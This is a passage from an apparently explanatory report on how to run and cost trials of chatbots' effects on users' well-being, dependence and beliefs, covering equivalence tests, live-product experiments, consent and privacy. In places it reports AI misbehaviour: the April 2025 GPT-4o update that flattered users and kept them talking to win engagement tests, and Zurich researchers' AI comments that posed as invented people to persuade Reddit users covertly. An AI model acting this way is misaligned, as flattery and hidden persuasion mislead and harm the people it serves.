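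A trial costs much less if it recruits only people who are susceptible to the harm. If an AI makes 10% of its users lonelier by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.1 SD, and a trial in the general population needs about 1,570 people per group. A trial that recruited only the affected 10% would need 16 per group, but it is difficult to identify those people beforehand.

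### Claiming that there is no effect

A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. *Bloom* (2025), a trial of a behaviour-change chatbot, had 54 participants and could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.78 SD between groups. The observed differences were about 0.2 SD or smaller. Participants improved over time by 0.59 to 0.75 SD, but the trial was too small to show whether the group they were assigned to affected their improvement.

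Researchers can use an equivalence test to support a claim of no meaningful effect. As *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) explains, they first choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider negligible for the purpose at hand. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect, and can call the effect negligible if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests at 5% each, one against a harm as large as the margin and one against an equally large benefit.

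Kirk and colleagues' results for friendly AI would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 SD. The 90% intervals, calculated from their published figures, are roughly −0.04 to 0.04 SD for emotional health and −0.01 to 0.09 SD for social health, so only emotional health would pass with a margin of 0.05 SD. Fang and colleagues had about 327 people in each of their three ChatGPT modes. With groups of that size, and before any adjustment for baseline scores, even a difference of exactly zero would have had a 90% interval of −0.13 to 0.13 SD. Their null result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of 0.1 SD.

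Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because anyone can pass a test by choosing the margin afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models that grade text, reports the smallest margin each of its null results would have passed, but for this reason treats these figures only as limits on how large an effect could be.

If the true effect is zero, a trial needs about 1,710 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the average effect is within a margin of 0.1 SD. Serious harm to a small group can still leave the average within that margin. A developer that reports "no effect on well-being" should therefore state the margin and say what it checked besides the average.

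### What a study costs

Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 to participants who completed all the surveys, plus the $80 or $5.71 for abstaining. If all 306 people in the two-week group and all 319 in the one-day group had earned the full amount, the total would have been about $40,000. Because some dropped out or lapsed, the real figure was probably closer to $30,000. Here is what other studies would cost with the same payments and 20% dropout:

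| Study | Finishers per group | People to recruit | Payments, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD, one comparison at the end | 1,570 | 3,925 | $256,000 |
| With baseline adjustment | 800 | 2,000 | $130,000 |
| With baseline adjustment and four follow-ups | 450 | 1,125 | $73,000 |
| One comparison, corrected for 81% compliance | 2,390 | 5,975 | $389,000 |
| A rise from 0.15% to 0.20% in a rare harm | 110,000 | 275,000 | $18 million |

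The second and third rows assume correlations of 0.7. Extra surveys are good value in this design because getting participants to give up AI costs far more than getting them to answer questions.

Groups of unequal size can save a little more. According to J-PAL, the cheapest design sizes the groups in inverse proportion to the square root of their cost per person. A person in the two-week group costs up to $102.25 and one in the one-day comparison group costs $27.96, so the comparison group should be almost twice as large. This would cut the $256,000 by about $23,000, but the team would have to find over 400 more participants.

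Recruiting participants may be harder than paying them. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 participants. At the same rate, a study of 3,925 people would require screening about 50,000, which may be more than one recruitment website can supply.

Kirk and colleagues, whose trial provided an AI, paid participants £12 an hour plus bonuses. If each of the 21 sessions took 15 minutes, including the questions, paying 2,000 participants would cost about £126,000 before bonuses. The French trial could be so large partly because it needed only two surveys per person and did not have to supply an AI.

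Zhao and colleagues list their payments but give no total budget, so the other costs can only be guessed. If the recruitment website charges a third on top of the $256,000 in payments, and two researchers at $120,000 a year each spend six months on the study, the total comes to about $460,000. That excludes the software that blocks the AI and the payments for screening. A large developer could afford this for an important release, but most university groups would need a grant.

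The time a study takes may matter more to a developer than the money. Each participant in the deactivation study took part for about five weeks, including the follow-up, and the results appeared about four months after the last surveys. A developer that waited that long for evidence on a new model might have replaced the model before the evidence arrived.

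## Running experiments inside a live product

The company that runs a chatbot can avoid many of these difficulties. It doesn't have to screen 50,000 people to find participants, because it already has users, and it can change what they get by changing a setting on its own servers. Outsiders can't change the product themselves, so Zhao and colleagues needed their browser extension. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers built their own assistant, got people to use it for weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 active users, giving some of them a version that argued against their views on a universal basic income.

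A developer can randomly assign users to different model versions, features such as memory, or defaults such as how warm the replies are. Months later it can check the logs to see what each group did. It can also survey users who consent and match their answers to the group they were in. Whether users must also consent to the experiment is a separate question. A trial of a rare harm with two groups of 110,000 people would involve only 0.22% of the users of a service with 100 million. But the logs cover only what happens inside the product, so the developer would usually have to ask users whether they had a mental-health crisis.

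### Five designs

| Design | Who gets what | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Random users get the new version for days or weeks | Effects that appear quickly |
| Staged rollout | A random part of the users gets a feature first | Features that everyone will get eventually |
| Holdout | A small random group keeps the old version for months or years | Effects that build up slowly |
| Encouragement design | Random users get an invitation to a feature that is open to all | Features the company can't impose or withhold |
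| Cluster randomization | Whole teams, schools or firms get the same version | Effects that pass between people who know each other |

Online platforms routinely run A/B tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the experience of experts from 15 platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

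These tests are often weak because of what they measure. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a conversational assistant with about 6,700 users per group. A retrained version raised the share of users who came back within a week by 2.6 percentage points, while total time in conversation stayed the same. Users also expressed appreciation more often and disagreed less. Both a better assistant and a more flattering one would produce these results.

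A long-running holdout can reveal that a change's long-term effect is the opposite of what a short test showed. Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its feed with fewer checks on quality, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted think such reversals are rare, but expect them in some cases, including changes to content quality. Making a chatbot more flattering may be a similar kind of change.

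Holdouts take a lot of work to maintain, and they rarely isolate a cause because everyone else keeps getting updates. If the holdout group ends the year less lonely than other users, the company knows that the year's updates together made people lonelier, but not which update did it. It would have to test the likely ones separately.

A staged rollout is easiest to justify when supply is limited. When Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, was new, firms could buy only a limited number of licences. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a lottery for these licences among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Over six months, the winners spent 1.3 hours a week less on email than the losers, with no significant change in time spent in meetings. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), most firms did not enter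 their highest-priority workers, who would have had only a 50% chance of a licence. The people with the most to gain may therefore be missing from the experiment.

Winning a licence did not make people use it. The median winner used Copilot in 39% of the weeks, and some losers got a licence anyway. The lottery therefore worked partly as an encouragement, and researchers can analyse it with the formula for encouragement designs:

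effect on people whose use changed = difference in outcome / difference in use

Dillon and colleagues estimate that using Copilot in at least half the weeks saved people 3.6 hours of email a week. Winning the licence lottery saved people 1.3 hours on average, which implies that it raised the share of such regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.3 / 3.6). The 3.6-hour estimate attributes all the savings to people whom the licence turned into regular users. People who used Copilot in a third of the weeks probably saved some time too, so 3.6 hours may be too high.

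A chatbot company could use the same design for a mode that asks users to try a task themselves before it helps. Suppose 30% of the people who get an invitation use the mode, compared with 10% of the rest, and using it improves unaided writing by 0.1 SD. The two groups will differ by only 0.02 SD on average, and detecting that takes about 39,000 people per group, compared with 1,570 for a difference of 0.1 SD. That is manageable if the outcome is recorded in the logs, but very expensive if everyone has to take a writing test.

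OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a cluster-randomized experiment with more than 1,000 students at Bocconi University. The researchers assigned whole class periods to get ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither, so students in the same room had the same access. Those with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale. But they had ChatGPT while doing the graded work, so the score doesn't show what they could do without it.

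### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described how it checked the sycophantic update of April 2025 before release. Automated tests of maths, coding, personality and other subjects generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. An A/B test with a small number of users tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Staff also talked with the model to judge how it felt to use, in what the company calls a "vibe check".

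*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the candidate that won the A/B test was called HH internally. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH went too far in validating users and keeping them talking, and staff opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some testers were concerned about tone and style, but that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company's release checks included neither a test for sycophancy nor its research on emotional reliance.

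OpenAI released HH anyway. By Sunday, two days after completing the rollout, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and later restored an earlier version.

The A/B test was a randomized experiment, and there is no reason to doubt its finding that people preferred HH. It estimated *Y*(new) − *Y*(old), but *Y* was approval and return visits, so Tomas, who comes back every morning to ask about his front door, would have raised HH's score. A larger test of the same outcomes would only have measured that preference more precisely.

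The comparison may also have missed harms that HH shared with the earlier version OpenAI restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that earlier version was one of those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would improve its A/B tests but didn't name any new outcomes for them. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than instant ratings, but people can be satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that does them no good.

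Tests of models' answers have improved since then. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 26 models for flattery, deference, attempts to prolong the conversation and similar behaviour. The best model, Grok 4.7, failed 13.8% of the checks. The test doesn't cover the effects of long-term use.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, but that it also tracks whether they return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. With that goal, OpenAI needs to measure other outcomes in its A/B tests to notice when people come back for bad reasons.

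### Published trials with other outcomes

AI developers have published few randomized studies of deployed products that measure outcomes other than engagement. Most are about work or learning. None seems to compare how different versions of a consumer chatbot affect dependence, beliefs or well-being among its ordinary users.

One of the most informative live experiments took place in early 2025 at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and warn them of possible errors. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without displaying them, so the researchers could see how often those clinicians would have been warned.

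The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the records, and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These clinicians may also have learned from it, since the share of their visits that initially triggered a serious warning fell from 45% to 35%. But patients did not report significantly better results. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

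Researchers outside OpenAI then ran a second trial of the tool, with 103 clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) again found better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A small benefit is still possible, but someone who had graded only the notes would have expected a clearer improvement in patients' health.

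OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tested their learning modes with students. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a study in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams with either ChatGPT's study mode or ordinary web resources. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics but showed no clear difference in neuroscience. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports an eight-week trial by Google DeepMind and its partners with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools. Those who used Gemini's Guided Learning gained 0.258 SD in maths over the comparison group. This partly fills the gap that Fan found in the evidence on learning modes.

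A much larger trial is under way in Estonia, where OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford planned to follow nearly 20,000 students for several months. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the trial combines chat logs with standardized tests.

### What Facebook's election studies showed

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* is a better example of linking product data to surveys, and a chatbot company could copy its design almost exactly. Researchers recruited 23,377 US adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook feeds. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook showed some of them less content from like-minded sources. The researchers invited participants to five surveys, two of them before the change, and linked the answers to what people saw and did on the site.

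The study was a partnership between Meta, Facebook's owner, and 17 outside academics, who took no money from the company. Michael Wagner, an independent observer, spent more than 500 hours watching the project. He called the work trustworthy in an interview (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*), but said the researchers had "independence by permission". They controlled the design and interpretation, but Meta paid for the study, kept the raw data and refused to build new features for them to test.

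Meta also guided the order of the papers. The first four came from experiments that its own researchers expected to show small effects. As Wagner notes, those papers were also the quickest to finish, so the order doesn't prove that Meta wanted reassuring headlines first. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta maintains that the academics had full independence throughout.

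A more serious problem was that around the start of November 2020, in the middle of the experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that a study of Facebook's feed algorithm did not account for these changes. University College Dublin says the changed algorithm cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual, which could make Facebook's ordinary algorithm look better than it was.

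According to Courthouse News, Meta said it had been open about the measures, while Wagner said the researchers had not discussed them much. The researchers agreed that readers shouldn't apply the study's results to other periods. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a wider tension between precise estimates and knowledge that applies broadly. AI developers also change safety filters and standing instructions without announcing every change. They could at least give outside researchers a dated log of everything that might affect either group in an experiment.

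### Threats and what it costs to deal with them

Many people use more than one assistant. If a less flattering version drives users to a competitor for praise, the measured effect of flattery will be smaller. This matters less for a release decision, since people would also switch if everyone got the new version. To find out whether flattery itself does harm, the company has to know what other assistants people use. Asking them is cheap but relies on their memory. Paying a panel to install a tracker is more accurate, but the panel will be smaller and less typical of users.

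Effects can also spill over to people who don't have the feature. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) calculates how much this dilutes the result for features that connect two people, such as an assistant that works only when both have it. If a holdout contains a share *f* of all users and an experiment contains a share *p*, the difference in exposure between the experiment's two groups is

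(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*/2)

of what it would be if everyone got the feature. With a 10% holdout and an experiment on 20% of users, this is 0.81, so a true effect of 0.1 SD appears as 0.081 SD. Dividing by 0.81 corrects the estimate if the effect is proportional to exposure.

When colleagues copy habits or share output, randomizing whole firms is safer than randomizing individual workers, but it takes many more people. With 100 workers per firm and 5% of the variation lying between firms, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 9,300 workers in each group instead of 1,570. The Copilot lottery avoided needing this larger sample, but the median worker had access to Copilot alongside only about 12% of their team, so the trial can't show whether meetings would change if everyone had it.

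To measure effects on families, the company could survey a relative of each user, with the relative's separate consent. Other effects reach everyone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the 2020 feed experiments could not detect whether ranking algorithms change what people choose to post. Similarly, if AI-written apologies become common, people may trust all apologies less. Detecting this would require comparing whole communities, and there are few to randomize.

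A developer may also update or retire a model before a study ends. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a six-month study would probably have spanned two or three. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would retire the model on 13 February 2026, when perhaps 100,000 people still used it daily. A developer can promise to keep both versions running until the study ends. This takes computing power and staff time, and participants miss later improvements, though urgent safety fixes should go to both groups. Alternatively, the developer can randomize a behaviour, such as how readily the chatbot affirms people, and maintain that difference between the groups through every update. The measured effect is then an average over several models.

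Some users will leave because of the version of the product they were assigned, which biases any survey of those who stay. Leaving can also be a good sign, for example when a user no longer needs to ask about something. The company therefore has to survey everyone it assigned to a version, including people who have left. To do that, it needs to get contact details and consent at the start, and it will probably have to pay people to reply.

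Researchers can also test whether the assigned condition predicts dropout, as *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) did. It found no significant link, and 2.62% of participants dropped out overall. But losing even a few participants matters when the outcome is rare. In the second Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues lost track of 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. That was only about 1% of patients, but they recorded just 102 treatment failures in the first group and 94 in the second. If treatment had failed for all the missing patients, the totals would have been 163 and 123.

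Low survey response causes a similar problem even if nobody leaves. In the first Kenyan study, Korom and colleagues had patients' reports for only about 38.5% of visits. People who like a chatbot may be more willing to answer its maker's questions, so a flattering version could attract more happy replies without making anyone happier. If 2% of 100,000 users answer a pop-up, the company gets 2,000 replies. It could get the same number by choosing 2,500 users at random and paying $20 for each reply, if 80% of them responded. That would cost $40,000 but leave far less room for bias.

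The company can also recruit people for the surveys before randomly assigning them to groups, as the Facebook researchers did. People who refuse are then missing from both groups, but the result applies only to the kind of people who accept. Since the logs cover everyone, the company can check whether the new version changed behaviour in the same way among people who refused as among those who accepted.

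## Consent, risk to participants and privacy

A developer that suspects a version of its chatbot harms people can confirm this in a trial only by giving some users that version and others something better. Every trial of a suspected harm has this problem, and a larger sample exposes more people.

### Real uncertainty

Medical researchers justify random assignment by equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which condition is better. If doctors know that one of two drugs is worse, they shouldn't assign patients to it at random. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that random assignment can be justified even if an individual doctor has a hunch about which treatment is better, as long as informed experts disagree.

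Friendly chatbots probably meet this condition, since trials disagree about whether talking to one makes people lonelier. A version does not meet it if staff have already seen it encourage delusions.

Even when the suspect behaviour is already on the market, a study can expose participants to risks they would not otherwise have met, unless they already use such a product. In a survey before Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of friendlier and colder models, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. For many of the others, a month of personal conversations with a friendly AI would have been new. The friendliest version was also much friendlier than the typical 2025 model.

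A team can avoid much of this problem by recruiting existing users and changing their exposure only in the direction it believes is safer. Zhao and colleagues did this when they paid daily ChatGPT users to stop. Taking a chatbot away has its own risks. Someone who talks to one on bad nights may have nobody else to call, so researchers need to ask about this first.

### Who has to follow which rules

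| Rules | Who must follow them | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| University ethics review | The university's own researchers | Company experiments in which those researchers play only a small part |
| US Common Rule | Researchers whose work a participating federal agency conducts or funds | Most research that companies pay for themselves |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data in the EU, and many outside that serve people there | Whether the experiment itself is safe |

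Under the Common Rule, last revised in 2018, an ethics board checks that researchers keep risks low, that the likely benefits justify the remaining risk, and that participants give informed consent. The board can waive consent if the risk is no greater than in everyday life, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. A study comparing two slightly different chatbot tones might qualify for a waiver, but one testing whether a chatbot deepens delusions would not.

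Many American universities apply these standards to all their research, whoever pays for it. A company that funds its own experiments can hire an ethics board or set one up, but the Common Rule generally doesn't require it to. State law sometimes does. Maryland, for example, extends the federal standards to all research on people in the state.

Under the GDPR, companies and universities both need a legal basis for using personal data, and stricter conditions apply to information about health, sexuality or political opinions. To use such information, researchers usually need explicit consent or a legal research exemption that requires safeguards. If a classifier labels an account "shows signs of depression", that label is probably health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that include a definition of scientific research,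 so a team should check which text is in force when its study starts.

### Facebook's feed and a Reddit forum

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of several hundred thousand users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) covers 689,003 people, including comparison groups. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers did not ask anyone how they felt, so people may have been matching the tone of their feed without any change in mood.

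The experiment arguably met the standard of equipoise, meaning that the researchers did not know which condition would be worse for users. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, later explained that the team wanted to investigate worries that friends' happy posts made people feel left out and that friends' gloomy posts drove them away from the site. But the researchers still needed consent despite this uncertainty. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although Forbes reported that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment.

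Two of the authors worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. The journal accepted that Facebook was not obliged to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company had not fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Facebook announced a stricter internal review later in 2014. A chatbot company and a university could still divide the work in the same way.

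From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. None of the forum's users knew they were arguing with an AI or taking part in a study. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one condition, the researchers used another model to guess a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that they could tailor the comment to that user.

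The university's ethics commission had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. The team decided not to publish, though a draft had reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

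The defence of the secrecy was that people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. That is a real problem, but secrecy gained little here, since the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, described earlier, compared AI with skilled human persuaders among people who had agreed to take part. The Zurich team also had a weaker excuse than Facebook, which was already choosing what people saw. Users would not have met the invented rape survivor without the Zurich experiment.

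### Is an untested release an experiment too?

Companies routinely change their products for all users without asking for consent. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it exposed far more people than any trial would have, and kept no comparison group to measure the update's effects on them. Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to see an experiment as risky while forgetting that the ordinary practice is just as untested.

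Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied how people react to randomized experiments in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. The director can print the steps on doctors' badges, hang them on a poster, or randomly assign patients to doctors with one or the other. Across 16 studies with 5,873 people, participants often rated the random comparison as inappropriate even though they accepted either policy for everybody. Some seemed to think that a policy needs consent when it applies to half of a population but not when it applies to all of it, and some that experts should already know what works. Neither belief explained the whole effect.

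*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) offers a simpler explanation, that people dislike a corporate experiment only as much as they dislike its worst condition. In five preregistered studies with 1,955 participants, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked each participant to rate both policies and the experiment. Many objected to the experiment while approving of both policies. So some of the aversion seems to be to experimenting itself, though a company shouldn't assume this explains every complaint it receives.

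This is a good argument for testing an update on some users before giving it to everyone. It doesn't justify keeping the test secret, and it applies only if both versions would be acceptable to release. A developer that suspects that one version fosters dependence is no longer in the position of Meyer's hospital director. It would be reasonable for developers to announce short tests of small changes and let people opt out, but to ask for individual consent to any trial that lasts for weeks and could affect people's relationships or mental health.

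### Safeguards in a four-week trial

Kirk and colleagues had approval from the UK AI Security Institute's review process and from an ethics committee at the University of Oxford. Participants gave informed consent and could use the "Report Harm" button to end a session and alert the researchers. At the end of each week, those who had discussed personal matters got links to information from the National Health Service, and those who had discussed politics got links to balanced news coverage.

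After the last session, the researchers explained what they had been studying, why people become attached to characters and machines, and what is known and disputed about AI consciousness. This explanation mattered because the friendlier versions had made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious and to seek its company in future. A later survey could test whether such an explanation reverses these changes. Saying goodbye also carried some risk, as 15.8% felt worse afterwards with the coldest version, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% with the others.

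Of the participants, 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study, and none reported a serious harm. This is reassuring about sudden distress, but someone who is growing attached to a chatbot, or coming to share its mistaken view of their marriage, has no reason to report harm.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) argues that the right to withdraw is not enough to protect participants, because harmful reliance can form quickly. It proposes that the chatbot watch for warning signs, steer participants towards stopping if the risk becomes too high, and alert the researchers in real time. But these protections make the chatbot safer than the product people use at home, so the trial may underestimate the product's harm. Sending the alert to a person outside the conversation, who contacts the participant only when necessary, would change the AI's behaviour less.

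Smaller studies can have staff present. In *PeerPen* (2026), participants read and answered posts about suicide and depression. They could pause, skip any task or leave without penalty. Interviewers were ready to offer a break, though nobody showed signs of distress.

### What screening leaves out

The most common protection is to exclude people at high risk. *Beyond Her* (2026) followed users of role-play companions for 14 days to see how their moods changed and when their conversations became risky. The team, which included a clinical psychologist, excluded everyone with an earlier medical or psychological diagnosis. This rule would have excluded Tomas, whose daily checking grew by 40 minutes with a chatbot.

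*Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of chatbots modelled on the user, excluded people who had thoughts of suicide or of killing someone, or who were struggling with severe mental-health problems. The participants had low to mild distress on average. The exclusions were sensible, but a developer can't tell from the results how such a chatbot would affect a user in crisis.

A larger sample can't solve this problem. Suppose 2% of a service's users have a condition that makes them vulnerable, and a new model causes a crisis in 5% of them but harms nobody else. If the service has 100 million users, the model causes 100,000 crises. A trial that screens out the 2% would find none of these crises, even with a million participants. Severe vulnerability isn't very rare either. About 1 in 300 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations described earlier showed signs of it, and those conversations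 tended to have a higher potential for distorted beliefs and actions.

Researchers can exclude a narrower group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study of a mental-health chatbot, specifically recruited people with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. It excluded those who needed a higher level of care, such as people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. A trial could also begin with people at low risk and admit others once the early results look safe, as drug trials do. Any design that assigns people at the highest risk to the chatbot behaviour suspected of causing harm is hard to defend. Clinicians could instead take patients who already use a chatbot, offer a random half of them a more cautious version, and monitor both halves.

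### Teenagers

These screened studies and the Kirk trial were all limited to adults, but up to 70% of American teenagers use AI companions, according to a report that Kirk and colleagues cite. The Common Rule normally requires a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement, and it allows little more than minimal risk when a study offers the child no direct benefit. Researchers can meet these conditions when they test a tutor, as the school trials in Turkey and Sierra Leone show. A trial that makes a companion more affectionate to see whether 14-year-olds become attached would almost certainly not meet them.

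Trials that reduce exposure are easier to justify. For example, researchers could randomly assign teenagers who already use an AI companion to a daily time limit or a less affectionate version. Requiring parental permission affects who takes part. A girl who tells a chatbot about fights at home may not want her parents to know she uses it, and she may be one of the users researchers most need to hear from. An ethics board can sometimes waive parental permission, but the study then needs another adult she can go to for help.

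### Deception and debriefing

Researchers who tell participants that a chatbot will flatter them can't measure how flattery affects people who don't expect it. A consent form can withhold this detail without lying by saying, "You will talk to one of several versions of an AI, and we will explain the differences at the end." Participants then know that they aren't being told everything. Active deception, such as presenting an AI as a human, needs a stronger reason and a full explanation afterwards.

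Researchers should quickly debrief participants who might act on a falsehood, as Costello and colleagues did in their conspiracy experiments. A team that wants to measure how long a false belief lasts can choose a harmless one, such as an invented history of a bridge, and correct it a month later. A month is too long to wait if the false belief is about vaccines or a participant's partner.

### Deciding when to stop

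A stopping rule sets out in advance what would end a trial early. Suppose that equal numbers of people talk to a warm and a plain chatbot, and that the team records every serious incident, such as a suicide attempt. It could stop the trial if a certain number of the first 10 incidents happen in the warm group:

| Stop if the warm group has | Chance of stopping if both versions are equally safe | Chance of stopping if warmth triples the risk |
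|---|---|---|
| 8 or more of 10 | 5% | 53% |
| 7 or more of 10 | 17% | 78% |

The lower threshold is the better choice here because missing a harm would damage participants' health, which is worse than losing time and money to a false alarm. When the threshold is reached, the team can pause the trial while people with no stake in the study review the cases and decide whether to continue. Even so, the rule would miss a tripled risk about one time in five, and 10 people would already have been seriously harmed before a pause. A trial therefore also needs a rule for individuals, for example that anyone whose weekly distress score passes a set level stops using the chatbot and gets a call from a clinician.

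Participants who reach the distress limit must stay in the analysis, and reaching it should itself count as an outcome. If the team treats them as ordinary dropouts, it removes the cases it was looking for, and the more harmful version may appear safe.

### Chats, surveys and other people's secrets

Linking conversations to survey answers reveals more than either does alone. For example, a survey may show that someone is lonely, and their chats may show that the loneliness began with an affair. People should therefore be able to agree to the survey without handing over their chats, and to share their chats with the company but not with outside researchers. For their year-long study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues asked for consent again before the second survey and let only the study's authors see the data. Asking again makes sense because a year later people may have written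 things they did not foresee when they first agreed.

The condition being tested can also change how much people reveal. In the Kirk trial, participants were fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the AI (68 out of 100 on average), and slightly more comfortable with the friendlier versions. For half the participants, GPT-4o also summarised earlier conversations so the chatbot could remember them. A consent form should list every model and company that will process what people write.

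In the earlier Character.AI survey, people who donated their chats used a browser extension that let them review the conversations and delete sensitive passages before sending them. This helps protect privacy, but the deleted passages may be the ones that show dependence or distress. Asking donors how much they removed, and roughly what it was about, would give some idea of what is missing.

If a company uses its logs to compare people who refused a study with those who joined, looking up the individual records of those who refused ignores their refusal. Group figures, such as the average number of messages per day, would usually be enough, and the company can state in the invitation that it will calculate them.

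Conversations also include information about people who haven't agreed to take part in the research, such as a husband who may be having an affair, a colleague who drinks, or a patient whose symptoms a nurse describes. Ibrahim and colleagues value chat logs for their realism and scale but warn of serious privacy concerns. The user's consent doesn't resolve these concerns, and asking the husband for his would betray the user's confidence. The GDPR protects his data too, and normally requires researchers to inform people whose data they get from someone else. It makes an exception for research where informing them would take disproportionate effort or defeat the purpose.

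The practical way to protect privacy is to keep as little data as possible, for example only a classifier's labels, as in the ChatGPT study by Phang and colleagues. Quotations need care even when the source is public, because readers can use a search engine to trace an exact sentence to its writer. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which analysed Reddit posts and interviews, therefore replaced usernames with codes and paraphrased what people had written.

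## Replacing some human studies with cheaper tests

Developers update their models faster than anyone can run month-long trials, and every trial of a suspected harm puts some participants at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that cheap tests could replace some of these trials once human experiments have shown which model behaviours cause which outcomes. For example, if a trial showed that warm replies make people more attached to a chatbot, a developer could score the warmth of each new model on a fixed set of prompts. The warmth score would be a proxy, a quick or cheap measure used in place of a downstream outcome.

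### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

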